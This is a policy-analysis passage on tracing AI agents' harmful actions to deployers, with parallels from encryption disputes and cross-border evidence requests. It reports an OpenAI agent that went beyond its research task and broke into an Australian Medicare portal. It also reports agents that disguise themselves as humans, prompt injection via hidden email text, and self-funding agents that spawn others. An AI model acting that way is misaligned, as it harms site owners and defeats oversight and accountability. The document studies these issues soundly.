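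This also gives guilty deployers an excuse. A deployer who told an agent to steal data can claim that a web page hijacked the agent, just as a person can claim that someone else was using their phone. The agent's log might disprove the claim if the deployer could not have edited it, for instance because a separate organisation held the log, as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose.

### Sub-agents, copies and shared accounts

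When one agent enlists others, a trace can find the right task but blame the wrong participant. Suppose a user allows a shopping agent to spend $200. The shopping agent hires a second agent to compare prices, and a third to pay. If the third spends $900, an investigator can look for the point at which the permission grew. Otsuka and colleagues state the rule that delegation should follow: each grant may narrow the permissions but never widen them. With *P*₁ as the set of actions the user allowed, *P*₂ as what the shopping agent passed on, and so on, every valid chain satisfies

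*P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ *P*₃

If the shopping agent gave the payment agent a limit of $1,000, the second step breaks the rule, and the shopping agent's operator needs to explain why. If the limit was still $200, the fault lies with the payment agent or the service that accepted the payment.

This test detects only excess authority. Every permission may have been wide enough to allow the unwanted business-class ticket, so an investigator would have to compare the instructions each agent received with those it passed on. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April that no standard for verifying a delegation chain with several steps was in use.

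A trace can lead to the wrong party because software can be copied exactly, along with any private key stored in its files. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee that only one copy is using an identity unless the identity is tied to particular hardware. If a company runs 50 copies of its own agent under one identifier, a victim can still find the company. But a contractor who kept the agent's files, including the key, after leaving the company could run another copy for private purposes, and that copy's signatures would point to the company.

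Shared accounts are the most common problem. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The rest let agents use humans' credentials. If 12 employees' agents use one key, a trace ends at the key. That may be enough for a customer who wants to sue the employer, but the employer can't tell which employee to question. When an agent uses an employee's own credentials, the trace looks more precise but may be worse, because the log records the agent's actions as the employee's, even those it took while the employee was away.

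### Counting agents

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law can't hold anyone accountable without first answering the question "Which AI Did It?" "Thin" identification, which ties an action to a human principal, is enough to find the deployer but not always enough to prevent the next harm. If a deployer runs 700 agents and one of them keeps defrauding customers, somebody has to decide which copies, memories and instructions to shut down.

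They propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Humans would own it, but AIs would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts and sue or be sued in its own name. A victim would trace a harmful action to an A-corp and claim against its assets. Nobody would need to work out which AI instance had made the decision, much as a customer can sue a shop without knowing which employee wired a faulty lamp.

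The A-corp is also supposed to sort the agents into stable groups. An AI that controls an A-corp would need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue its own goals, so it would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. An A-corp whose agents worked against each other would lose money and eventually disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect that over time each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and that the threat of a lawsuit would matter to it.

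The A-corp proposal is an ingenious way to avoid counting instances, but it depends on much behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Agents would have to care about keeping resources and be able to judge each other's goals. A malicious owner might also give an A-corp very little money, let it cause harm and abandon it. The proposal also still needs an accurate trace, because if someone steals an A-corp's credentials and uses them to cause harm, the victim will sue the wrong A-corp.

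### Four links at 95%

Even a fairly reliable record becomes less so when an investigator has to combine it with others. The fraudulent laptop order described earlier needed four links:

1. from the order to a session at the agent provider
2. from the session to a customer account
3. from the account to the user who delegated the task
4. from that user to a legal person

Suppose each link is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole chain is right is

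0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

In a chain of four links, nearly one trace in five fails even though every company involved can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each link would have to be right about 98.7% of the time. Extra sub-agents make this harder by adding links. With ten links at 95%, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time.

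The 81% figure assumes that errors in the four records are independent, which is probably false. If the same faulty clock or stolen password corrupts all four, the errors fall in the same cases, and the chain could be right as often as 95% of the time. If the errors never coincide, the chain is right 80% of the time, so 81% is near the bottom of the possible range. But when errors share a cause, the four wrong records will agree with each other and look convincing.

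It also matters whether a failed trace gives no answer or a wrong one. Suppose each link fails 5% of the time, with the record missing in 4% of cases and pointing to somebody else in 1%. The four-link chain then produces a name 85% of the time (0.96⁴), and about 4% of those names are wrong. If courts requested 10,000 traces a year, they would receive about 8,500 names, of which about 350 would belong to the wrong people. A court might reasonably accept that error rate when deciding whom to question, but not when deciding whom to convict or whose bank account to freeze.

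### What agents make easier

Some of these problems should be easier to solve for agents than for people on WhatsApp. A phone doesn't usually record that its owner saw a rumour on a website and retyped it, but an agent's software can record, in order, every instruction the agent received, every page it read and every tool it used. In the letting agency's case, a complete log would contain the email with the hidden text, so an investigator could continue past the agency to the account that sent it. The trace might then stop at a disposable email address, but it would still get further than any of the messaging schemes could.

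Signed delegation also helps because a delegation token can show who authorised the next agent, whereas a forwarded message doesn't show whether the previous sender approved of it. If each participant signs its own grant, a dishonest sub-agent can't forge one from an honest user without that user's key.

Recording this information about agents also raises fewer objections than recording private conversations, at least when the agents work for businesses. A company that already logs its purchases is unlikely to object to logging the agent that makes them. But for personal agents, the most accurate trace would be about as intrusive as reading the user's messages.

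### What a pilot should measure

A government that wanted to require agent identifiers could first test how often they lead to the right person. It could hire a team to stage several hundred harmless incidents, keep a private list of who was really behind each one, and ask investigators to trace them. Some should involve stolen credentials, planted instructions, several sub-agents, copied agents and shared accounts. The organisers would then publish, for each type of incident:

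- how often the trace gave no answer
- how often it ended at the wrong account
- how often it found the right account but the wrong person
- how often it found the right deployer but missed an outsider who had hijacked the agent
- how long it took to clear somebody whom the trace had wrongly identified

An overall accuracy figure would be misleading, because most agents do nothing that anyone needs to trace. Suppose a registry handles a million agent sessions, and thieves with stolen credentials are behind 1,000 of them. The registry links the other 99.9% to the right deployer. But thieves cause a disproportionate share of the harm. If victims request traces of 400 harmful sessions, and 200 of these used stolen credentials, half the traces will lead to an innocent person.

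The test also has to be large enough to catch rare errors. If investigators trace 30 staged incidents and never name the wrong person, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without an error show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To promise fewer than one wrong name in 100, a registry would need about 300 successful traces in a row. To make that promise for both stolen credentials and ordinary mistakes, it would need about 300 for each.

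## Can those who mean harm avoid the identifier?

A registry would be little use against a deployer who stayed out of it, even if it never named the wrong person. Opponents of encryption mandates have made this argument since the 1990s. They said that if one country weakened its products, criminals would get theirs from another. Researchers counted the alternative products to support the argument.

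### 805 products, then 546

While the United States still restricted exports of strong encryption, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. At least 167 of these used strong algorithms. An earlier round of the survey, in December 1997, had found 656 products. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the export rules, paid for part of the work. That is a reason for caution about the conclusions, but less so about the list of products, which the researchers published.

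The export rules also helped foreign sellers. Brokat, a German firm, grew from almost nothing in four years by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and came to hold half of Europe's internet banking market. A country that required every agent to carry an identifier might likewise lose honest customers to foreign agent providers if those customers disliked the rule enough.

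*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise and found 865 products from 55 countries. Of these, 546 came from outside the United States, and 44% of those foreign products were free. The 1999 count of foreign products was higher, but both counts were incomplete. Some of the foreign products were also hard for any one government to control. For example, when the anonymous developers of the encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, other programmers continued it in France, Germany and Tanzania.

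Schneier and colleagues conclude that a mandatory backdoor would fail because people can easily switch to products without one. They concede that it would catch criminals who are "too stupid" to notice it or "too lazy" to switch, but they expect the police to catch those people through other mistakes. Their survey is good evidence that criminals could switch, but it doesn't show how many would, because it counts products rather than users. A code library by one Algerian programmer counts as much as an app with a billion users.

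At an event where American officials called for a mandate, the German prosecutor Markus Hartmann said criminals would "just turn to different services", MIT Technology Review reported.

### Phones made for criminals

Some criminals had already left the mainstream apps, although no mandate had given them a reason to. EncroChat sold encrypted phones for about €1,000 each and charged €1,500 for every six months of service, so the first year cost about €4,000. It promised perfect anonymity and had more than 60,000 users.

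According to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023), French police began investigating EncroChat in 2017 because they kept finding its phones during operations against organised crime. They found that the company used servers in France, and eventually placed a technical device that got them past the encryption. French and Dutch investigators shared their findings with other countries. By June 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests.

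The FBI secretly ran the Anom network, so the police did not have to break in. Distributors sold more than 12,000 Anom devices in 100 countries, promoting them as "Built by criminals for criminals". One distributor won customers by comparing Anom with EncroChat and a similar service, Sky ECC, both of which the police shut down. The FBI collected more than 27 million messages, and the investigation led to about 1,200 arrests (U.S. Attorney's Office's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*).

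These cases support Schneier and colleagues on one point, since serious criminals did pay a lot to avoid ordinary products. But doing so put them on a small network where so many users were suspects that the network itself was worth investigating. The police got into it without a rule that weakened the security of everyone else's phones.

Even so, EncroChat produced only about one arrest for every nine users, and Anom one for every ten devices, and some of those arrested may not have been users. Investigators can sometimes read suspects' messages on mainstream apps too. *German police read WhatsApp messages without cracking encryption* (Corvin, 2026) describes documents, reported by the news site Netzpolitik, on how German police do this.

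Courts have also begun to limit what prosecutors can do with the results. An Italian court excluded all the Sky ECC chats that France had supplied, because the defendants could not challenge in either country how police had gathered and transferred them (Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026), a defence lawyers' account). Austria's Constitutional Court ruled in October 2026 that foreign chat logs can be used in Austria only if obtaining them did not violate Austrian fundamental rights, according to a press release about a defence lawyer's cases, APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026). In December an adviser to the EU's top court argued that suspects abroad should in principle be able to challenge the French operation before a French judge (Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026)).

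A company that advertised untraceable AI agents would probably attract the police, as EncroChat did. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer has not joined such a network, so the police would have to find that person by piecing together individual clues.

### Most criminals use what everyone else uses

Supporters of mandates reply that a rule can be useful even if it doesn't catch the cleverest criminals. *Attorney General Delivers Address on Encryption at Cybersecurity Conference* (Kannan, 2019) reproduces a speech in which William Barr, then US attorney general, made this case. Barr said that criminals rely on phones and the internet "like everybody else", and that the government was concerned with consumer products, not the customised encryption of large businesses. He gave the example of a Mexican drug cartel that had used WhatsApp to coordinate murders of police officers.

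Barr gave what he called a crude illustration, in which society can either give consumers 99% protection against cyber threats and the police 80% of the access they want, or give consumers 99.5% protection and the police no access. He thought society should obviously choose the first. But Barr invented the 80% figure, which matters most here.

*Attorney General Barr is Wrong About Encryption* (2019), a reply supported by seven civil-liberties and technology groups, also made a prediction. It objected that a mandate would burden most people while the few it was aimed at switched to something else.

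The cartel is a weaker example than it looks, because it might well have left WhatsApp once the police could read its messages. Barr said that cartels were moving to platforms designed to block lawful access, so this one may have chosen WhatsApp because the police couldn't read it. The number of offenders a mandate would reach depends on how many use mainstream products now and how many of those would stay. If 80% use them and half of those would leave, the mandate would reach 40% of offenders.

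The argument from mainstream products has some support in the case of agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Rules for a few companies would cover most of the best-known products. But the study selected widely used, ready-made agents, and someone planning a fraud may not use one of these.

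Agents also differ from encryption in a way that helps the case for identifiers. A gang that switches to a foreign messaging app only has to persuade its own members to install it. An agent used to buy laptops with a stolen card has to deal with a shop, which can refuse agents without an identifier. Like spending caps, refusal does little against hackers or an agent that only publishes accusations.

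### Ways to stay outside

A deployer can run an open-weight model without any AI company seeing it. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, point out that a small desktop computer can now run a model with 27 billion parameters, so its work goes undetected under any rule that depends on large data centres. They add that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it, and that users can change its behaviour within hours.

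In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Leicht draws the opposite lesson from the encryption disputes. Leicht argues that encryption escaped control because it was hard to get hold of, whereas advanced AI depends on expensive, centralised infrastructure that governments can reach, but still expects today's most dangerous capabilities to reach consumer hardware eventually unless someone intervenes. Both views can be right at different times, since a rule for AI companies might catch most users of the most capable models this year and fewer users of equally capable ones later.

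An agent can also work inside its user's ordinary browser or app session, where it may look just like the user. Loosemore therefore tells organisations to prepare for two futures, one in which agents declare themselves and another in which many are practically indistinguishable from humans. Bot-detection software can sometimes spot automation, but it can't establish whether the user authorised it.

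Some commercial agents also disguise themselves as human users. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents they studied mimicked human traffic, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and only seven published stable identifiers. A service that treated every disguised agent as hostile would block well-known commercial products.

Some deployers will use a stolen identifier or register through a straw principal. Their agents will pass the check and so look better than unregistered ones. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a paper on verifying agents on the web, adds that a simple script can use an authenticated agent's identity, so passing the check doesn't even establish that an AI agent is present.

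Finally, there may be nobody for a court to reach. Hadfield and colleagues worry about AIs without a human principal that run on poorly monitored infrastructure. Hu and Rong describe experiments in which agents earn cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing and create new agents. A registry might name the person who started such an experiment, but that person might be unable to stop the agent. Hu and Rong compare this to Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that ran as a program on a public blockchain. A Dutch court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running.

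### Checks on money, computers, addresses and models

Governments could instead require identity checks where agents get what they need. These checks would apply whatever model the agent used, and the agent would not have to carry an identifier.

| Where | What an identity check would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | People who pay for an agent's services or receive its proceeds through a bank | Harm that involves no money, stolen accounts, much cryptocurrency |
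| Cloud computing | People who rent the server or chips that an agent runs on | Private hardware, hijacked servers |
| Domain names | People who run an agent's website or publish its signing keys | Agents that use other people's websites |
| Model providers' accounts | People who use a company's model, including through their own software | Open-weight models run elsewhere, stolen or resold accounts |

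Payments have the most established checks. Marino and Juels (2026) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that US rules require financial institutions to identify their customers and use that knowledge to stop dangerous transactions. Banks can also freeze an account, which may help a victim more than learning the account holder's name would.

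Anyone can create a cryptocurrency address without giving a name, and nobody can freeze or reverse a transaction. Regulators therefore concentrate on the exchanges where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and on companies that store customers' keys. Marino and Juels warn that some exchanges enforce identity checks poorly or operate from countries that don't require them.

Strict checks at banks could make this worse. Hadfield and colleagues expect agents that can't use ordinary payments to move to cryptocurrency. They suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse to use it unless a human explicitly tells them to. That might restrain an agent seeking money on its own initiative, but a thief would give the agent that instruction.

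A check on cloud customers might have helped Scott Shambaugh, because the rental company could have kept its record of who paid for the agent's server even after the server was deleted. But the check would have to cover cheap servers, because an agent can run its software on a small rented machine and send the demanding work to a model elsewhere. A rule for people who rent large numbers of AI chips would not cover the person renting that machine.

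Checks on domain name buyers would be most useful against fake shops and fraudulent agent providers. A request signature leads to a website, and the registrar that sold the domain could supply the buyer's name. Such checks would add little in Shambaugh's case, because the agent contributed its code through GitHub, or in cases where the registrar had confirmed only that an email address worked.

Model providers are best placed to learn what a deployer wanted, because they may have the instructions as well as the account. If every provider verified its customers, switching among several, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, would also become less useful. The operator would have left a name with each provider, and an investigator would need only one of them, but would still have to work out which companies to ask.

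Rules on customer identity were uneven in 2026. Banks and many cryptocurrency exchanges had to identify their customers. Hadfield and colleagues discussed stricter checks that governments could introduce before an agent rents AI chips, but they thought that extending bank-style checks across the economy would be "onerous and hard to implement effectively or uniformly". AI companies also set their own limits. Hu and Rong contrast Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which only selected partners could use in May, with models available through an ordinary account. A provider can reasonably ask more of someone who wants a model that is good at hacking than of someone who wants help with a shopping list.

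If each of the four checks stopped half of malicious deployers, and the failures were independent, only one in 16 would get past all four. More could get past in practice, because a good stolen identity might work at every check and few agents need everything on the list. An agent that runs on private hardware and posts insults through a free account may not face any of these checks.

### How suspicious is an unsigned request?

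A shop that can't identify every deployer might still learn something from which agents decline to sign their requests. Suppose 1,000 agents visit, 950 honest and 50 malicious, and 10% of the malicious ones sign, perhaps with stolen identities. That leaves 45 malicious agents unsigned.

If 90% of the honest agents sign, 95 do not. The share of unsigned agents that are malicious is

45 / (45 + 95) = 45 / 140 ≈ 32%

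If only 20% of the honest agents sign, 760 do not, and the share is

45 / (45 + 760) = 45 / 805 ≈ 6%

Since 5% of all the visitors are malicious, the missing signature has told the shop almost nothing in this case.

| | 90% of honest agents sign | 20% of honest agents sign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious agents refused | 45 | 45 |
| Honest agents refused | 95 | 760 |
| Honest agents refused for each malicious one | about 2 | about 17 |
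| Malicious agents that get in | 5 | 5 |

Refusing unsigned agents stops the same 45 malicious ones whether many or few honest agents sign, but it turns away eight times as many honest agents when few sign. If the shop loses $10 of profit on each honest agent it refuses, the policy costs it $950 when signing rates are high and $7,600 when they are low. The policy is worth it only if each malicious agent would have caused an average loss of more than $21 or $169 respectively. A jeweller might accept the policy at the higher figure, but a shop that sells phone cases would not. Neither sum includes the harm to customers, such as the disabled user whose agent can no longer order groceries.

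Actual signing rates are probably closer to the low case or below it. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, a software vendor's guide, lists OpenAI among the companies that sign agent traffic in production, but describes signing as "still niche on the open web". If Arkose Labs' figure of 97.7% for undeclared agents applied here, about 928 of the 950 honest agents would be unsigned. Only 4.6% of unsigned agents would then be malicious, slightly below the average for all visitors, so a shop would have no reason to distrust them.

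The calculation also assumes that malicious deployers don't react. If shops began to refuse unsigned agents, more of them would obtain an identity. Suppose the share of malicious agents that sign rose from 10% to 60%, while 90% of honest agents signed. The shop would still refuse 95 honest agents but would stop only 20 malicious ones, and the other 30 would enter with valid signatures.

A shop also cannot refuse an agent it mistakes for a human. Suppose it recognises 80% of the unsigned honest agents, which make little effort to hide, but only 20% of the unsigned malicious ones. Even if 90% of honest agents signed, the shop would refuse 76 honest agents to stop nine malicious ones. Most shops would do better to admit unsigned agents with lower spending limits and require a signature only for purchases where fraud would be expensive.

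### What to measure

Signing rates would be fairly easy to collect. A shop could record whether each agent signed its order, wait a few months for banks to reverse fraudulent payments, and then compare the signing rates of the honest and fraudulent orders. An overall signing rate of 60% wouldn't show whether signatures help distinguish the two, because fraudulent orders might be signed just as often as honest ones. Staufer and colleagues' figures can't provide these rates, because they count products, and one popular agent may send more requests than the other 29 combined.

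The share of harmful incidents caused by agents outside any scheme is just as important. Investigators could sort a large sample of incidents by what they found:

- The agent had a valid identifier that led to its deployer.
- The agent had an identifier that the deployer had stolen or borrowed.
- The agent had no identifier, but a bank, cloud company or model provider had verified the deployer.
- The agent had no identifier, and no company had verified the deployer.

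If most serious incidents fell into the last group, a registry would mainly collect the names of harmless people. If most fell into the third group, courts could find deployers through records that companies already keep, and faster legal orders might do more good than a new identifier. A registry would look most worthwhile if many deployers without identifiers were like the careless businesses described earlier, which would have registered if the law had required it. Investigators should ask separately whether a deployer would have registered, since a missing identifier doesn't necessarily mean that the deployer wanted to hide, as the case of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face showed.

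A sample of incidents used to measure an identifier scheme's coverage would have to include frauds that first looked like the work of humans. Agents that pass for their users are among the hardest to bring into any scheme, and victims are unlikely to report them as agents. Counting only reported agent incidents would therefore make the scheme look more complete than it was.

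## Which country can order an identity revealed?

A bank, cloud company or registry may know exactly who deployed an agent but be in a different country from the victim. A court's orders normally have force only in its own country, so the victim's police must get another government to help or find a way to pressure the company that has the records. Governments faced the same problem with encryption. The United States tried to persuade other governments to adopt key escrow, Britain pressured a foreign company, and India wrote a rule under which every trace ends at somebody in India.

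### Key escrow without allies

In the early 1990s US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. Selling it at home was legal. But as Jarvis and Martin explain, many manufacturers did not want to make two versions and sold the weaker, exportable one everywhere, so the export rule also weakened encryption inside the United States.

The government later used these controls to bargain. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys instead of 40-bit ones if they promised to build key recovery, a later name for key escrow, into future products. With 16 more bits, a thief would have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as many keys to try. The offer would last two years, and a company that made no progress could lose its licence after six months. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop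 such products, and it grew to more than 50 members. Some members may not have been committed to key recovery. Within a year Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company RSA was a founding member, was attacking it in the *New York Times*.

The plan also depended on other governments, because the US wanted each country to run a compatible system with its own rules for access. At the OECD, a group of 29 mostly rich countries, France supported the American position, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil-liberties grounds. Britain supported it at first but became less willing after Labour won the 1997 election. In May 1997, an OECD policy paper did not endorse key escrow. In October, the European Commission rejected key escrow, arguing that people who feared monitoring might prefer to stay offline.

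Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer until 1994, thought a company could solve the problem of foreign customers by storing the keys for products sold in Turkey there, under the control of Turkish courts. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that nobody wanted to try this. It would have worked for a call between two people in Ankara, but for a call from Ankara to Berlin, the governments would still have had to decide whether a Turkish order, a German order or both could authorize its decryption.

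Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute and concluded that the technology industry's fear of losing foreign customers was the main reason the policy failed. Most interviewees agreed, though they were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and one former NSA official didn't think industry had much influence. The OECD and Commission decisions made the industry's argument much harder to answer, because companies could now point to governments that did not want the product.

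The export controls lasted a little longer. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech and that the munitions rules restricted it unconstitutionally, though a judge in Washington had dismissed a similar challenge. President Clinton then moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export list, and the litigation started again under the new rules. By 1998 a presidential advisory committee had found that American software companies were working with foreign suppliers who could provide the encryption that the Americans could not export. In January 2000 the government relaxed the controls, allowing companies to sell consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review, but kept them for embargoed countries.

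A registry of agents' deployers would be easier to divide by country than a store of telephone keys, because each deployer could register in its own country. But the victim's government would still need the deployer's government to open the record, and the negotiations of the 1990s broke down before anyone settled a similar question.

### Britain's order to Apple

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to maintain access to its customers' encrypted cloud data. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to keep the technical means to help investigators. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers ask DNI to reassess UK cyber, intel ties* (2025), the *Washington Post* revealed the order on 7 February and reported that it covered users worldwide.

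The dispute concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that stores the keys to most of a customer's iCloud data only on the customer's devices. Without it, Apple holds many of those keys and can give readable data to police who have a warrant. On 21 February Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK. Apple's support page lists ten kinds of data that lost the option of end-to-end encryption, including backups, photos and notes. Another 15 kinds, such as health data and stored passwords, remained end-to-end encrypted, as did iMessage and FaceTime. Customers in every other country could still use the setting.

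American politicians objected strongly. Wyden and Biggs (2025), a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman, urged the administration to give Britain an ultimatum. Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence (2025), replied in a letter of 25 February that neither Apple nor the British government had told her about the order before the press reported it. She wrote that forcing a company to open Americans' encrypted data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy, and that an agreement between the two countries barred Britain from demanding the data of US citizens or anyone in the United States. President Trump likened Britain's action to something one hears about in China.

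British officials then began to retreat. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, set out the sequence in a November 2026 judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026)). In July 2025 an unnamed official told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. But on 1 October the newspaper reported that the Home Office had issued another order in September. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, which summarises later *Financial Times* reporting, says the new order applies only to UK users. Two British officials said Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw.

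Apple had challenged the original order in early 2025. The tribunal dismissed that claim after what it described as a change of circumstances, presumably the withdrawal of the order. Apple brought a new claim in July 2026, and Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have a separate one. The government argued that confirming that a notice existed would damage national security. On 19 November the tribunal rejected this argument and stated that Apple had received a notice.

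The notice's contents are still secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), new users in the UK still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection as of 21 November. Existing users will have to turn it off eventually, but Apple had apparently set no deadline. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026), the journalist Alexander Martin thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the setting. A government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain the help it had long given the police.

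If the press reports are right, Britain got much of what it wanted at home but had to drop its demand for access elsewhere. It got that much because Apple can change a setting for one country and the British market is worth keeping. A registry would have fewer ways to satisfy such an order. Apple could stop offering a setting to new customers, but a registry that already holds a deployer's name must either disclose it or refuse.

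Wyden and another member of Congress told the tribunal that Apple had needed Britain's permission to discuss the order with the US government. Britain allowed Apple to brief the attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but not to give Congress further details. A registry under a similar order might be unable to tell a deployer's government that a foreign state had asked for the deployer's name.

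### The first sender inside India

When a message comes from abroad, India's traceability mandate treats the first person to send it within India as its originator. If someone in Dubai invents a rumour about a temple and sends it to a cousin in Lucknow, who forwards it to a family group, an order under the rule would identify the cousin.

Indian police can question the cousin, who may know where the rumour came from, but they have no power to question the person in Dubai. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the cousin committed an offence. But for every foreign rumour, the rule makes the service identify someone who did not write it. The service would also have to work out who was in India, and an Indian phone number is a poor guide because people take their phones abroad.

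A government could treat foreign agents similarly, by holding the local business that used one responsible for it. EU law has long made a company that imports a defective product liable as if it had manufactured it. Holding the business responsible would be fairer than the rule is to the cousin, because the business, like an importer, can choose its suppliers, buy insurance and write a contract that lets it recover any damages it pays. The method fails when nobody local used the agent, as when a foreign agent breaks into a company's systems.

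India also has to make WhatsApp comply. In April 2024 Tejas Karia, a lawyer for WhatsApp, told the Delhi High Court that if the company had to break encryption, "then WhatsApp goes". Karia argued that no other country had such a rule and that WhatsApp would have to store millions of messages for years. In July the IT minister told parliament that the company had not told the government of any plan to leave.

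Neither side had to act on its position while the case was pending. WhatsApp has hundreds of millions of users in India, so leaving would hurt the company and be very unpopular with voters. A small agent provider with a few thousand Indian customers could also threaten to leave, but few people would notice if it did.

### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government gave parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public data.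 OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for reporting security flaws |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
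| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

The email arrived 83 days after the breach. It gave Australia the deployer's name and offered evidence and a briefing. As with the false tip in Philadelphia, an agent identifier would have helped only if someone had noticed the agent, and Services Australia apparently had not.

Australia knew that OpenAI was responsible, but that did not settle what it could make the company do. The government might want to preserve the agent's logs and examine its instructions, which OpenAI's cooperation made easier. It might also want to stop similar agents, fine the company or prosecute somebody. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge the company, according to an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of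 Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Hacking offences usually require intent, and OpenAI said the breach was unintentional.

The government has since accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), they include considering a duty to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Britain already has such an offence for bribery, under which a company can be guilty because it lacked adequate precautions, even if its directors did not intend the crime. With a similar offence for AI agents, prosecutors would not have to prove that someone behind the software had criminal intent.

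Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". OpenAI would probably pay an Australian fine because it wants Australian customers. A deployer with no customers, staff or money in Australia could ignore an order to pay.

### A fraud across four countries

Suppose an agent poses as a supplier and persuades a dental clinic in Melbourne to pay a false invoice for $80,000. The agent carries a sealed identity from a registry company in Germany and runs on a rented server in the United States. Its deployer lives in Brazil.

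| Who | Where | What Australian police want | How they can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Australia | The agent's pseudonym, the emails, the payment details | Directly, with the clinic's consent |
| Cloud host | United States | The customer's account, payment card and logs | An order under an agreement with the United States |
| Registry | Germany | The name behind the pseudonym | A formal request to the German government |
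| Deployer | Brazil | Bank records, devices and a trial | A formal request to the Brazilian government |

The usual formal request is for mutual legal assistance. The police send it to a central office in Australia, which checks it and passes it to the German authorities. A German prosecutor then decides whether German law permits the disclosure, and may need a court order to obtain the record. The answer returns by the same route. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Other countries may be faster or slower, but a request that passes through so many offices will rarely be answered quickly.

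The registry could not simply obey an Australian court, because EU data protection law normally requires a foreign court's order to be backed by an international agreement. If each request took ten months and the police waited for Germany's answer before contacting Brazil, they would not see the deployer's bank records for 20 months.

Police can get data from the cloud host more quickly. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, makes American companies produce data under a US warrant even if they store it abroad, as Nextgov's *US spy chief directs legal review of UK’s Apple backdoor demand* (2025) explains. It also lets the United States sign agreements under which each country's police can send orders directly to the other's companies. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. When Britain signed, its government expected the wait to drop from between six months and two years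 to weeks or days. If the host gave the Australian police a genuine name in a month, the police could see the Brazilian bank records after 11 months instead of 20.

These agreements cover only serious crimes, which for Britain and Australia means offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. They also apply only to private companies that offer communications, storage or computing to the public. A cloud host clearly qualifies, but a private registry might not. The two state bodies that run China's sealed identities would not qualify even if China had an agreement.

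Britain and Australia are also not allowed to use the agreements to target Americans. If a deployer's identity is sealed, police may not know the deployer's nationality until they open the record. A registry could solve this by storing each deployer's nationality and country of residence separately from the name, and checking them before answering a request. It would then need to verify both, which is harder for the many people with two passports.

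Speed also determines whether the evidence survives. The host must keep its logs for at least

*R* = *D* + *T*

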